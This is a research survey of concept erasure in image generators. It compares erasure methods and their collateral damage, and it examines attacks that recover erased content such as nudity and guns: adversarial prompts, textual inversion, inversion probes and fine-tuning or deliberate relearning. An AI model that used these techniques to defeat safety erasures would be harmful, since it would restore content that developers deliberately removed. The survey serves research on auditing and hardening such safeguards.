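Upman and colleagues attribute collateral damage to the features that a target shares with its neighbours. The vector for Snoopy encodes both this particular dog and the outlines and flat colours of cartoons in general. A method called AdaVD subtracts that whole direction from the cross-attention values, so it weakens other cartoons too.

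Their alternative, CARE, first collects the value vectors of M concepts to keep and stacks them as the rows of a matrix B. If t is the target's value vector, CARE replaces it with

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is large along directions that matter to the kept concepts, so its inverse shrinks those parts of t. The setting γ controls how much. When it is very large, d points the same way as t and CARE does the same as AdaVD. Smaller values protect the kept concepts more. During generation, CARE changes each value vector v to

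v − δ (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) d

where δ is a gate that is close to zero when v has little in common with the target.

A toy example with two directions, one for "cartoon" and one for "Snoopy", shows the effect. Let Snoopy's vector be t = (1, 1) and Mickey Mouse's be (1, 0). Suppose the concepts to keep all have the vector (1, 0), γ is 0.5, and the gate is fully open. Then d is about (0.67, 2), which points mostly towards "Snoopy".

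| Vector | Before | After removing t | After removing d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Mickey | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.3) |

Removing t deletes Snoopy but also removes half of Mickey's cartoon component. Removing d also eliminates Snoopy's distinctive component, but it leaves 90 percent of Mickey's cartoon component.

The real results show the same pattern, though the improvement over AdaVD is smaller. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the target's description, fell from 28.5 to 20.3 with AdaVD and to 19.4 with CARE. The drift in pictures of Mickey, measured by FID, was 118 with MACE, 5.7 with AdaVD and 4.4 with CARE, so most of the gain over older methods came with AdaVD.

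CARE had more trouble erasing two characters at once. After it erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD and 26.6 for the unedited model. CARE's erasure was weaker than AdaVD's, but in exchange it preserved SpongeBob and the other retained characters better.

Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, control both the direction of a change and its timing. They run prompts about the target through the model and find the few directions in which its internal features vary most, giving more weight to prompts closer to the target. They then train small add-on modules to remove the target. If Δh is the change a module makes to the features and Δh⊥ is the part of it outside the chosen directions, training penalises the ratio

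‖Δh⊥‖ / ‖Δh‖

During generation, each module activates only when enough of the current features lie along the target's directions. When the modules start also matters, because the early denoising steps determine the picture's layout. Starting the modules earlier removed more of the target but disturbed neighbouring concepts, so the researchers chose a separate starting point for each target.

Erasing Snoopy with GRACE changed pictures of ordinary dogs less than erasing him with ESD, with FID scores of 24.5 and 35.2. SPM was close to GRACE at 26.4, and its slightly lower CLIP score for Snoopy indicates stronger erasure. GRACE's advantage was clearer when 50 celebrities were erased at once. A face classifier still recognised 83 percent of the celebrities meant to be kept, compared with 79 percent for MACE and 90 percent for the unedited model. GRACE's figure was 89 percent when only ten were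 erased, so the damage grew with the number of celebrities erased. Erasure was also incomplete, as a search for hostile input vectors recovered nudity in 41.5 percent of cases.

GRACE's penalty protects only what lies outside the target's directions, so it doesn't protect ordinary dogs along any directions they share with Snoopy. CARE does protect shared directions, but only for concepts similar to those in its bank. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that methods that edit only the part of a picture where the target appears still need to determine what to preserve. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) aims to preserve close relatives of the target that were unavailable during training. This is a more realistic goal than protecting a fixed list, because a developer can't list every neighbour in advance.

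### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

Better methods have reduced collateral damage, but it might never reach zero. Wang and colleagues argue that for many concepts it can't. They look at the activations of one cross-attention layer and define a concept's region as all the activations that come from prompts that produce it. The overlap κ is the fraction of the target's region that other concepts share. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the damage:

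γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here γ is the average change in the activations of the other concepts (not the γ setting in CARE), and ε is the highest chance of the target appearing that the developer will accept for any prompt. L is the most that the chance of the target appearing can change per unit of movement in the activations.

Suppose a prompt produced a horse every time before the edit. To reduce that chance to ε, the edit must move the activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so their activations move too. If the theorem holds, accepting almost complete removal does little to limit the damage, since raising ε from 0 to 1 percent lowers the minimum by only 1 percent.

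Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbours. STEREO left the target in only 3.5 percent of images from indirect prompts, but scored 18.0 for preserving neighbours. SEOT, which changes the text vectors during generation, scored 85.1 for preservation but left the target in 24.5 percent. STEREO also did more damage where the estimated overlap was greater, scoring 32.0 for preservation on castles (overlap 0.27) and 1.8 on dogs (0.89).

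The theorem assumes that the chance of producing a concept changes smoothly with the activations, and that erasing the concept changes the activations by at least some minimum amount. The researchers tested the first assumption by varying prompts within the unedited model, but the proof compares the unedited model with the edited one, so the test supports the assumption only indirectly. The theorem's limit also applies to activations, and a change in activations doesn't always make the picture visibly worse.

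A more serious difficulty is that the "neighbours" of dogs include puppies and labradors, which a developer who wants to erase dogs would also want to erase. Mares, which are horses, account for 0.78 of the estimated 0.81 overlap for horses. Much of the measured overlap may therefore lie inside the target, and some of the measured damage may be successful erasure. Successful erasure can't explain all of the damage, because STEREO also ruined pictures of donkeys. Erasing castles heavily damaged their neighbours despite the small overlap, which suggests that a better method could spare more of them.

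Overlap also depends on the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with six small language models trained on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let articles on biology update only a small reserved set of weights. The longer they did so, the more separately the model represented biology. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared how much other knowledge was lost at the same level of forgetting. With two methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much as the most entangled one, and with the third, about three-quarters as much.

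This is good evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage and that training can reduce it, although the change in training may have altered other properties too. Nobody has shown the same for image generators. The approach might work for a character such as Snoopy, whose pictures are easy to sort from the rest. Nudity would be harder, because a model uses the same knowledge of anatomy to draw a nude and a swimmer.

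*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers a more optimistic theorem about a different problem. It concerns representations, the vectors that a model uses to stand for words or texts. An employer might want to remove gender from the vectors of job applications, for example, and keep everything else. Let X be the original vector, A the concept and Z the vector after erasure. Erasure is perfect if I(Z; A) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The theorem limits what can survive:

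I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows A.

Suppose there are four equally common vectors, two for women and two for men. Identifying one of them takes two bits, one of which is gender. The erasure can pair each woman's vector with a man's and give both the same output. The output then identifies the pair, which is one bit, but not the gender. Perfect erasure here loses only the information about the concept. If the two groups have differently shaped distributions, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information.

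The researchers tested their method on artificial data, word vectors, and text embeddings, and their theorem does not directly apply to image generators. It assumes that every vector belongs to exactly one group, so the boundary between groups is sharp. It also deals with hiding a fact about existing vectors, whereas a developer of an image generator wants certain pictures never to appear, whatever anyone types.

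Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, apply mutual information to image generators anyway. Their method, SCORE, trains the generator against a second network that tries to tell from a picture whether the prompt contained the target. If the second network can do no better than chance, then I(C; X) = 0, where C records whether the prompt contains the target and X is the picture. From this they derive a theorem that an erased concept cannot return in combination with another, independent concept C′, provided that the concepts are disentangled:

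if I(C; X) = 0, then I(C; X | C′) = 0

The conclusion doesn't follow, even for independent concepts. Suppose one prompt in 20 contains the word "beautiful", whether or not it also contains "horse". When a prompt contains "horse", the erased model draws a horse exactly when the prompt also contains "beautiful". When a prompt doesn't contain "horse", the model draws one at random, one time in 20. Suppose also that the horse pictures have the same distribution for both groups of prompts, and so do the other pictures. A picture then gives no information about whether its prompt contained "horse", so I(C; X) = 0. Yet the model draws a horse for every prompt that asks for a beautiful horse. The proof assumes that C contributes no information once C′ is fixed, which is what it was supposed to show.

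Even a correct version would guarantee less than it seems to, because C describes the prompt, not the picture. A model that drew the same horse for every prompt would satisfy I(C; X) = 0. The condition that concepts be disentangled also excludes many important cases. Fu and colleagues give dogs as an example of an entangled concept that is hard to erase cleanly, and they argue that erasing such concepts necessarily reduces image quality more.

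They also acknowledge that new paraphrases and composite prompts may still bring back traces of an erased concept. In their tests, hostile rewordings succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against SCORE, compared with 25.7 percent against MACE. That is a large improvement, but they measured it on a sample of prompts, and the theorem can't guarantee the same result for other prompts.

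## Whether the model has lost the content or only avoids it

A model edited to erase horses may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may still be able to but avoid doing so when prompted. Ordinary prompts produce no horses in either case. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, proposed definitions of the two mechanisms and tests to tell them apart.

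### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues call an erasure guidance-based avoidance if it interferes with the way the prompt steers the picture. They call it destruction-based removal if it lowers the model's unconditional likelihood of producing the target, which is the chance that the target appears when no prompt steers the picture at all. Bayes' rule shows how the two differ:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)

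Here p(x) is how likely the model is to produce the picture x without a prompt, and p(c | x) is how strongly it associates that picture with the prompt c. Avoidance changes p(c | x) so that the word "horse" no longer leads to pictures of horses, while destruction lowers p(x) for those pictures.

Suppose the original model draws a horse in one of every 1,000 unprompted images. Pure avoidance would leave that rate unchanged, while destruction might lower it to one in a billion. A tester could in principle measure the difference by counting horses in unprompted images, but a less common concept, such as one celebrity's face, would appear too rarely for this test to work.

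The mechanisms should also produce different results when someone tries to get the content without the usual words. A model that only avoids horses should draw one again when given some other input that leads to a horse, such as an unfamiliar text vector or a half-finished picture of one. If the model has lost the ability to draw horses, those inputs should fail too. Losing that ability should also harm its drawings of similar animals, such as donkeys and zebras, more than avoidance would.

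Some methods leave the image network unchanged, so by design the model only avoids the content. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, retrain only the first block of the text encoder, so that prompts about Van Gogh produce vectors close to those for "painting" or close to random ones. They count leaving the image network alone as an advantage, since the edited encoder also works with FLUX without further training. When a method changes the image network, only experiments can show whether the model has lost the content or only avoids it.

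### Five ways to look for erased content

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They generated more than 100,000 images with five kinds of probe.

- **Searching for an input.** Textual inversion adjusts the vector of a made-up word until the erased model reproduces pictures of the target. UnlearnDiffAtk looks for hostile prompts instead.
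- **Supplying part of an image.** The erased model receives a picture of the target with the middle blanked out and fills the gap. This is called inpainting.
- **Finishing a picture.** The original model carries out the early steps of generation and the erased model does the rest.
- **Adding noise.** Extra randomness during generation can lead the model to pictures it would otherwise rarely reach.
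- **Guiding by a classifier.** A small separate network estimates whether the unfinished picture contains the target, and the program nudges the picture to raise that estimate.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the researchers had not erased.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing, short start | Finishing, longer start | Unrelated concepts |
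|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The seven methods perform similarly under ordinary prompts, and those results give a developer little reason to prefer gradient ascent to UCE. Their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred under textual inversion, which searches for an input vector that makes the model draw the erased object. With such a vector, the UCE models drew the erased object almost as reliably as objects that had not been erased (71.2 against 75.0 percent). This is what we would expect if the models only avoid the object,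 and it makes sense because UCE changes only how the text prompt influences the image.

For gradient ascent, the rate was 0.6 percent both before and after the search. These models draw everything worse, with only 52 percent accuracy on unrelated concepts, which could be part of the reason. But general damage on that scale would only cut a 71 percent recovery rate to about 50 percent, so the models have also lost something more specific to the target.

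It is harder to tell whether STEREO removes the content or only avoids it. Its models never produced the target under ordinary prompts, and textual inversion brought it back in only 6.3 percent of images. That low rate is weak evidence of removal, because STEREO trains against searched text vectors much like the ones this probe uses. The rate rose to 21.2 percent when the erased model finished a picture that the original model had begun. RECE shows a similar gap, with 7.2 percent under UnlearnDiffAtk and 45.4 percent when finishing a picture. A low score against one kind of attack may only mean that the developer prepared for that attack.

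Papernotes' outside summary of the published paper *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* also lists results for classifier guidance. The rates were 45.6 percent for UCE, 30.2 for task vectors, 5.8 for STEREO and 3.7 for gradient ascent. Combining the classifier with added noise raised the rate to 75.6 percent for UCE and 20.3 for STEREO, but only to 4.1 for gradient ascent.

The researchers also examined the images each model generated for the target's name as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the target gradually degraded and drifted towards a nearby concept. With ESD, the change was more abrupt, and the substitute images varied more. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing techniques rely on avoidance, though they treat the distinction between avoiding content and losing it as a matter of degree, with task vectors and STEREO showing some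 features of both.

The three methods from which textual inversion recovered the least erased content also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, which fits the trade-off between reach and collateral damage. The bottom row of the table is therefore not a recommendation, since few people would use a generator that fails on nearly half of ordinary requests. The study also tested only concepts that are easy to recognise, and none as broad as violence.

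### Two results that are hard to interpret

In the inpainting test, the classifier recognised the target in 61.7 percent of the pictures completed by the gradient ascent models, compared with 69.1 percent for UCE and 77.7 percent for the unmodified model. These scores are weak evidence against the result for gradient ascent, because the classifier scored the whole picture and the tester had supplied about four-fifths of it. If only the door of a church was masked, for example, the classifier could still recognise the church from the rest of the picture.

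The classifier's score with the gap left blank is missing. The gradient-ascent models contributed almost nothing if the classifier recognised 60 percent of those pictures, but a lot if it recognised 20 percent.

Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in a different measurement by calculating the CLIP score only for the area that the model had filled in. The unmodified model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. Under ordinary prompts, gradient ascent produced images that scored 24.3, and the classifier recognised almost none of them. Comparing the two gradient-ascent scores is rough, because one is for a patch and the other for a full image, but it suggests that the gradient-ascent models put little of the target into the gap, while UCE, whose score rose from 22.4 under ordinary prompts to 26.9, put in rather more.

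With added noise, the rate rose from 4.4 to 21.9 percent for UCE and from 3.6 to 30.7 percent for ESD-x. Extra noise may well help, but these figures don't show by how much, because the researchers also made 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP judged closest to the target. Even without extra noise, a model that drew the target in 1 percent of its images would draw it at least once in 24 independent tries about 21 percent of the time. A standard sampling program that adds an ordinary amount of noise already gave 16.9 percent for UCE.

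This hardly matters for a safety claim, since a user can retry as often as a researcher can. It matters more for judging whether the model is only avoiding the content. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives the target concept some chance of returning, but the proof assumes that the model still holds traces of the concept, which is the question to be settled.

### Running a picture backwards

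An earlier study, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), took existing pictures of an erased concept and used inversion, which works backwards through the edited model to find starting noise from which it would reproduce them. The study then measured how likely that noise was, on the reasoning that a model that had really forgotten churches, for example, should need very unusual noise to draw one.

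They compared each set of target pictures, E, with a reference set, R, of ordinary photographs:

relative distance = D(E) / D(R)

D is the distance between the likelihoods of the noise recovered for a set of pictures and the likelihoods of random noise. If the ratio of D for target pictures to D for other pictures is near 1, the model can reach the target pictures from noise about as normal as the noise for any other picture. A high ratio would suggest forgetting. In the researchers' made-up example of a good outcome, the ratio is 43.

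Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style, the highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many erased models scored about the same as the unmodified one, and the reconstructions were close to the originals. Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten well-separated noise grids for each picture they examined in more depth, so blocking one route to a picture would leave others open.

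The weak point is the meaning of "likely". For a grid z of n random numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

(n/2) log 2π + ‖z‖²/2

which depends only on the length of z. Stable Diffusion's grid has 16,384 numbers, so genuine noise scores about 23,250, give or take 90. The noise for one church picture scored 23,050, which is close to typical. But any grid of about the right length gets a similar score, whatever picture it leads to. A winning lottery ticket is just as likely as any other ticket, and the odds of winning depend on how many winning tickets there are. The study shows that winning tickets exist for churches, not what share of all tickets they make up.

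Finding noise that makes the model produce the target is enough to refute a claim that no input can, because anyone with the weights can choose the noise. It gives little evidence of how often random noise would produce the target. The procedure also starts from a picture of the target, and someone who already has that picture gains nothing when the model reproduces it.

Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and ran inversion on the result. The erased model reproduced the scrambled picture well enough that, with the squares back in order, CLIP's match to the word "church" was only 10 percent lower than for the original. The reconstruction was poorer, and the noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations from typical, so the problem did show up in their measure. But no model learns scrambled churches from its training data, so the test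 shows that inversion can make a model reproduce a picture it has no particular knowledge of.

### Whether a probe finds the content or supplies it

Every probe that starts from pictures of the target, or from the original model, supplies information about the target. If the erased model then generates the target, that information may have come from what the model retained or from the probe.

The probe in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also inverts pictures of the target, but with an empty prompt, so that it bypasses any edit to the meaning of words. Without further restrictions, it could make a randomly initialised network reconstruct the target. Such a network has had no training, so the content can't have come from its weights. This is less surprising given that generation without added randomness is close to reversible when the steps are fine enough, so almost any picture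 has some starting noise that leads to it, whatever the network has learned.

Their remedy is to rule out implausible routes. In normal diffusion, the expected squared length of the noisy latent at step t is

ᾱ_t ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) n

where z₀ is the finished latent, n is how many numbers it contains and ᾱ_t is the share of the picture that remains at that step. The false reconstructions passed through latents far shorter than this, so *TINA+* penalises such routes. Xiang and colleagues report that the penalty suppresses the false reconstructions and that the probe still recovers erased concepts from models edited with 12 different methods.

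That is a real improvement on inversion alone, but a random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A model trained without images of horses can still draw donkeys, saddles and fields, so a probe could probably get something horse-like from it far more easily than from a random network.

Freezing a model's weights ensures that a test leaves the model unchanged, but a text vector learned in the test can still carry information into the model from the examples it is fitted to. So *PROBE* (2026), a paper on erasure in video generators, doesn't answer the objection when it argues that anything its test recovers must come from information already in the weights. The test freezes all the weights and learns only one new text vector, but it fits that vector to videos of the target.

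How much of a picture an input can carry depends on the input's size. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has as many numbers as the latent picture, so it can carry the whole picture. A single text vector has only 768 numbers. If one such vector produces many different churches from many different noise grids, the model must be providing most of the detail, such as the bricks and windows. The 71.2 percent for UCE is therefore much better evidence of retained content than a faithful reconstruction of one photograph.

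Recovering removed content with textual inversion still doesn't prove that the model retained it, because the method can also produce things that were never in the training data. Researchers first developed it for personalisation. A user could give a generator a few photographs of, say, their own cat, and get a new word for that cat, stored as a vector, without changing any weights. The generator could draw that particular cat because it could already draw cats in general, and the vector supplied the rest.

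In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used stricter comparisons. They recorded the original model's activations for pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the target, such as one with a cat and one with a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, to help find the features that the erasure had weakened most. They then shifted the erased model's activations by a fixed amount along those features, using values from the original model.

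The researchers tried this on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. In the better of their two main versions, the target appeared in 40 percent of images on average, compared with 2 percent for pushes along random features and 4 percent for pushes taken from another concept. Counting a combination as recovered if either version succeeded, they recovered 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for artistic styles, characters and logos.

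These comparisons show that not just any disturbance of the network brings the target back. But the push itself may contain the target. One further test suggests that it does, at least in part, because the push could produce the target even when the prompt didn't include it. Shi and colleagues say that their audit measures how the model responds to a supplied direction, and they leave open how much of the target the erased model has kept.

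Some apparent recoveries were also only partial, such as images with cat fur but no cat. For cats erased with UCE, the exploratory success rate was 76 percent, but a fresh test with the procedure fixed in advance succeeded in only 7 of 48 images (about 15 percent), compared with none for random features. That falls short of the 20-point margin the researchers had required for a recovery. Human raters reported a higher success rate in a sample from the same combination, finding both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

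### The control that would settle it

The best comparison would be a model with the same design, trained on the same data without the target concept. It would have the same general drawing ability as the erased model, and researchers could run the same search on both with the same effort. If textual inversion recovered churches from this comparison model 5 percent of the time, nearly all of UCE's 71 percent recovery rate would reflect what the edited model had kept. If it recovered them 70 percent of the time, the search itself would explain the recovery, and UCE would have done about as well on this test as leaving churches out of the training data.

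This control is rare because training from scratch is expensive, and a full set of controls would need a new model for every concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), a paper on how later fine-tuning affects erasure, also notes the cost of training from scratch.

As a cheaper substitute, a researcher could run the same search for something that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as a newly invented cartoon character, and see how often the search succeeds. The new character would have to be about as hard to draw as the erased one, which is difficult to arrange. Another option is to use small generators, because a university group can afford to train several with and without a given concept. However, a small model may represent concepts differently from a large one.

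A failed search also needs a control. The 0.6 percent result for gradient ascent might mean that the model has lost the object, or that the damaged network no longer responds properly to any vector found by search. Running textual inversion on the same model for an object that nobody erased would distinguish the two. If that search succeeds about as often as ordinary prompts do, the model can still use a new word, and its failure to draw the erased object is much stronger evidence that it has lost the object.

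## Whether erasure survives later training

Textual inversion and inpainting leave an erased model's weights unchanged, but people who build on an open-weight model routinely change them. A shop may want pictures of its own vase, or a family pictures of its own dog, neither of which was in the generator's training data. Training a new generator would cost far too much, so they fine-tune an existing one on a handful of photographs. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) notes that online platforms now offer fine-tuning as a service, which has made it widely accessible.

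DreamBooth, a common method, trains the network to connect a rare word with a new subject. LoRA leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them, while Custom Diffusion retrains only a limited set of parameters. Any of these methods can disturb an erasure. Persistence is the extent to which the erasure survives such training.

Whether erasure survives later training depends heavily on what the new training images show. In innocent retraining, none of them shows the erased content, and the user may not know that the developer erased anything. In deliberate relearning, someone trains the model on the erased content to get it back. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) calls the innocent user an "unintentional attacker" and gives the example of someone fine-tuning a model with nudity erased on beach photographs or classical sculpture. Keeping the weights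 private doesn't remove the problem, because companies that fine-tune models for customers can weaken their own safety measures in the same way (*Safety Alignment Backfires*, 2024).

### Four pictures of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* describes an experiment in which researchers erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods. They then used DreamBooth to train each resulting model on four pictures of one dog for 200 steps. Before and after this training, they tried to generate guns with ordinary prompts and with UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, two automated attacks that use adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a gun before and after training.

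| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 47 → 24 |
| Co-Erasing (uses pictures as well as words) | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 15 → 16 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 8 → 14 |
| SPM | 22 → 24 | 60 → 68 | 24 → 24 |
| Forget-Me-Not (weakens attention to the target) | 26 → 30 | 64 → 70 | 26 → 10 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 20 → 22 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 8 |

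ResAlign comes from Li, Gu and colleagues, and SHACE is the team's own method. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. If so, ESD went from about one picture with a gun to about 12, a clear change, but ResAlign and SHACE differ by only one picture on ordinary prompts after training.

Some P4D scores fell, including ESD's after training on dog pictures, although the other two tests of ESD produced many more guns than before. With Forget-Me-Not, P4D succeeded 10 percent of the time after training, while simply asking for a gun worked 30 percent of the time. An attack's score depends on how well its prompts suit a particular set of weights, and retraining changes the weights. Each score is therefore only a lower limit on what someone could get from the model, and a drop in one score doesn't show that the content has become harder to reach.

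The training method also matters. With LoRA, ESD's rate on ordinary prompts rose only to 6 percent. Alam and colleagues likewise found LoRA less disruptive than full fine-tuning for most of the robust erasure methods, though methods that were already weak failed with both.

Nudity came back more readily than guns with some methods. Co-Erasing's rate on ordinary prompts rose from 2 to 30 percent after DreamBooth training on the dog, and its P4D score from 12 to 84 percent. (As in RASteer's tests, the detector also counted feet, armpits and bellies.)

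### Training on something closer to the target

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. When the erasure method was ESD, a face classifier recognised the erased people in 14 percent of the model's pictures before fine-tuning and 95 percent after. With MACE, the rate rose from 4 to 39 percent. In a smaller test of MACE with ten celebrities erased, they began to reappear after 20 training steps.

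The researchers also found that users could get erased content without asking for it. After automobiles were erased from one model and it was trained further, it generated an automobile in response to a prompt for an airplane.

Li, Gu and colleagues took models from which nudity had been erased and fine-tuned them on two harmless image collections that include human characters and artistic styles. They tested the models with prompts from the sexual category of I2P, for which a detector flagged 36 percent of the unmodified model's images. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against hostile prompts, had cut this to 1.8 percent. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the rate rose to 10 percent with one collection and 30 percent with the other. Training against hostile prompts evidently did not make the erasure robust to small changes in the model's weights.

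UCE was the exception among the celebrity results, with its rate rising only from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect this is because UCE directly rewrites a name's meaning in the cross-attention layers. Training on captions about other celebrities is also unlikely to change the erased names' meanings much. Nudity has no single name, and UCE's rate for it rose from 28 to 54 percent in the dog experiment.

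Even where UCE's edit lasts, the erased content may be easy to reach in another way. Lu and colleagues recovered erased objects from UCE models in 71 percent of images by searching for a text vector that produces them. Complete removal has to survive retraining that isn't meant to restore the content, but surviving it is weak evidence that the removal is complete.

### Why harmless pictures undo an erasure

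Suriyakumar and colleagues studied a simplified generator, a single matrix W that estimates the noise in a noisy picture. Some directions in picture space belong to the erased concept, and erasure sets W's output along them to zero. They prove that when training resumes, the gradient (which determines how the weights change) has at least this size along those directions:

2√(1 − α) · √γ

Here α is the share of the picture that remains at that noise level, and γ measures how much the new training overlaps with the concept. Celebrities' portraits have a lot in common, so some overlap is likely.

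The proof shows that the weights change, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the concept returns. If the new pictures contain nothing along a certain direction, the best W removes anything along that direction as noise. The researchers also acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models.

Li, Gu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Ordinary erasure methods reduce harmful output at the model's current weights without accounting for nearby weights. A model can therefore look safe even though a small change to its weights in almost any direction would make it unsafe, and fine-tuning makes a small change. This would explain why the subject of the new pictures sometimes matters so little, though it simplifies fine-tuning by treating it as a random change.

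### Rehearsing the retraining

Their method, ResAlign, simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. It minimises

L(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L(θ_FT) − L(θ)]

L is low when the model is bad at reconstructing target pictures, and R penalises changes to its other pictures. θ_FT denotes the weights the model would have after fine-tuning, so the last term penalises any harmful ability that fine-tuning would restore. α and β balance the terms.

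Tracing how each starting weight affects the result through every step of fine-tuning would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as the θ′ that minimises

L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

where L_FT is the error on the new pictures. The second part keeps θ′ close to the starting weights, as brief fine-tuning does, and γ sets how close. (It is unrelated to the γ in the linear model.) With this approximation, the program needs only the endpoint of each simulation. It runs many of them with different pictures, learning rates and training methods, and the whole process takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

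In the test where AdvUnlearn ended at 10 and 30 percent, ResAlign rose from 0.1 percent to 1.9 and 6.9 percent. Most of the benefit came from varying the pictures used in the simulations. On the first collection, a version without simulations ended at 22.7 percent, simulating one fixed kind of fine-tuning lowered that only to 18.3 percent, and varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2 percent. The standard form of ResAlign needs pictures of the target, so it has the same legal limit as VisualErase.

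### Protecting parts of the network

SHACE builds on the idea that fine-tuning leaves some parts of the network nearly unchanged. Attention layers contain several heads, which run the attention calculation side by side with their own queries, keys and values. The team fine-tuned the unmodified model on five ordinary subjects, such as cats and backpacks, and tracked the output of every head. For each one, they found the eight main directions of its output before training, U₀, and afterwards, U, and calculated

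‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

This is 1 if the head still uses the same directions and 0 if it uses entirely different ones. They also measured changes in the size of the output, and they call a head stable if both the directions and the size change little.

When the team fine-tuned models from which other methods had erased content, the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to their original behaviour than other heads did. The team infers that later training tends to preserve and reuse these heads, so any part of an erasure stored in them is likely to wear off. SHACE therefore blocks all changes to those 30 heads during erasure. Its training otherwise resembles ESD's, with pictures of the target and a mixture of prompts added.

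Protecting the heads helped. Without it, the same method's rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0 to 34 percent after the dog training, compared with a rise from 0 to 6 percent for SHACE. But protecting 30 random heads gave a final rate of 4 percent, as did protecting the 30 lowest-ranked heads. Protecting the stable heads worked better against UnlearnDiffAtk, with a final rate of 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for the random heads and 38 percent for the lowest-ranked. But most of that gap existed before the dog training, when the rates were 10, 34 and 28 percent.

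The choice of heads therefore seems to affect how well SHACE erases guns initially more than how long the erasure lasts. Most of the persistence may come from limiting where the erasure can make changes, whichever heads the developer protects. The theory about stable heads could still be partly right, but this experiment gives it little support.

The practical result also held under other kinds of harmless training. The main test customised the model on a dog, and it could have been too easy because dogs were among the subjects used to choose the heads. But customising the model on a person or a vase gave a rate of only 4 percent. Two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads gave the same rate, and extending the dog training to 600 steps gave 8 percent. The model also learned the new dog about as well as an unmodified model did, so a developer can make an erasure more persistent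 without preventing ordinary customisation.

### Relearning on purpose

Liu and Zhang erased ten kinds of object and five artists' styles with ESD or UCE, then tried to make the models relearn them. They briefly retrained each model, either on example pictures of the target or with a training signal that reversed the erasure. They then used a classifier to check whether the model could generate the objects again.

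| Method | Unmodified model | After erasure | Retrained on pictures | Retrained with the reversed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

In a timed test on one object, the process took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Creţu and colleagues gave 20 years as an example of the delay a developer might want to impose for the most harmful content.

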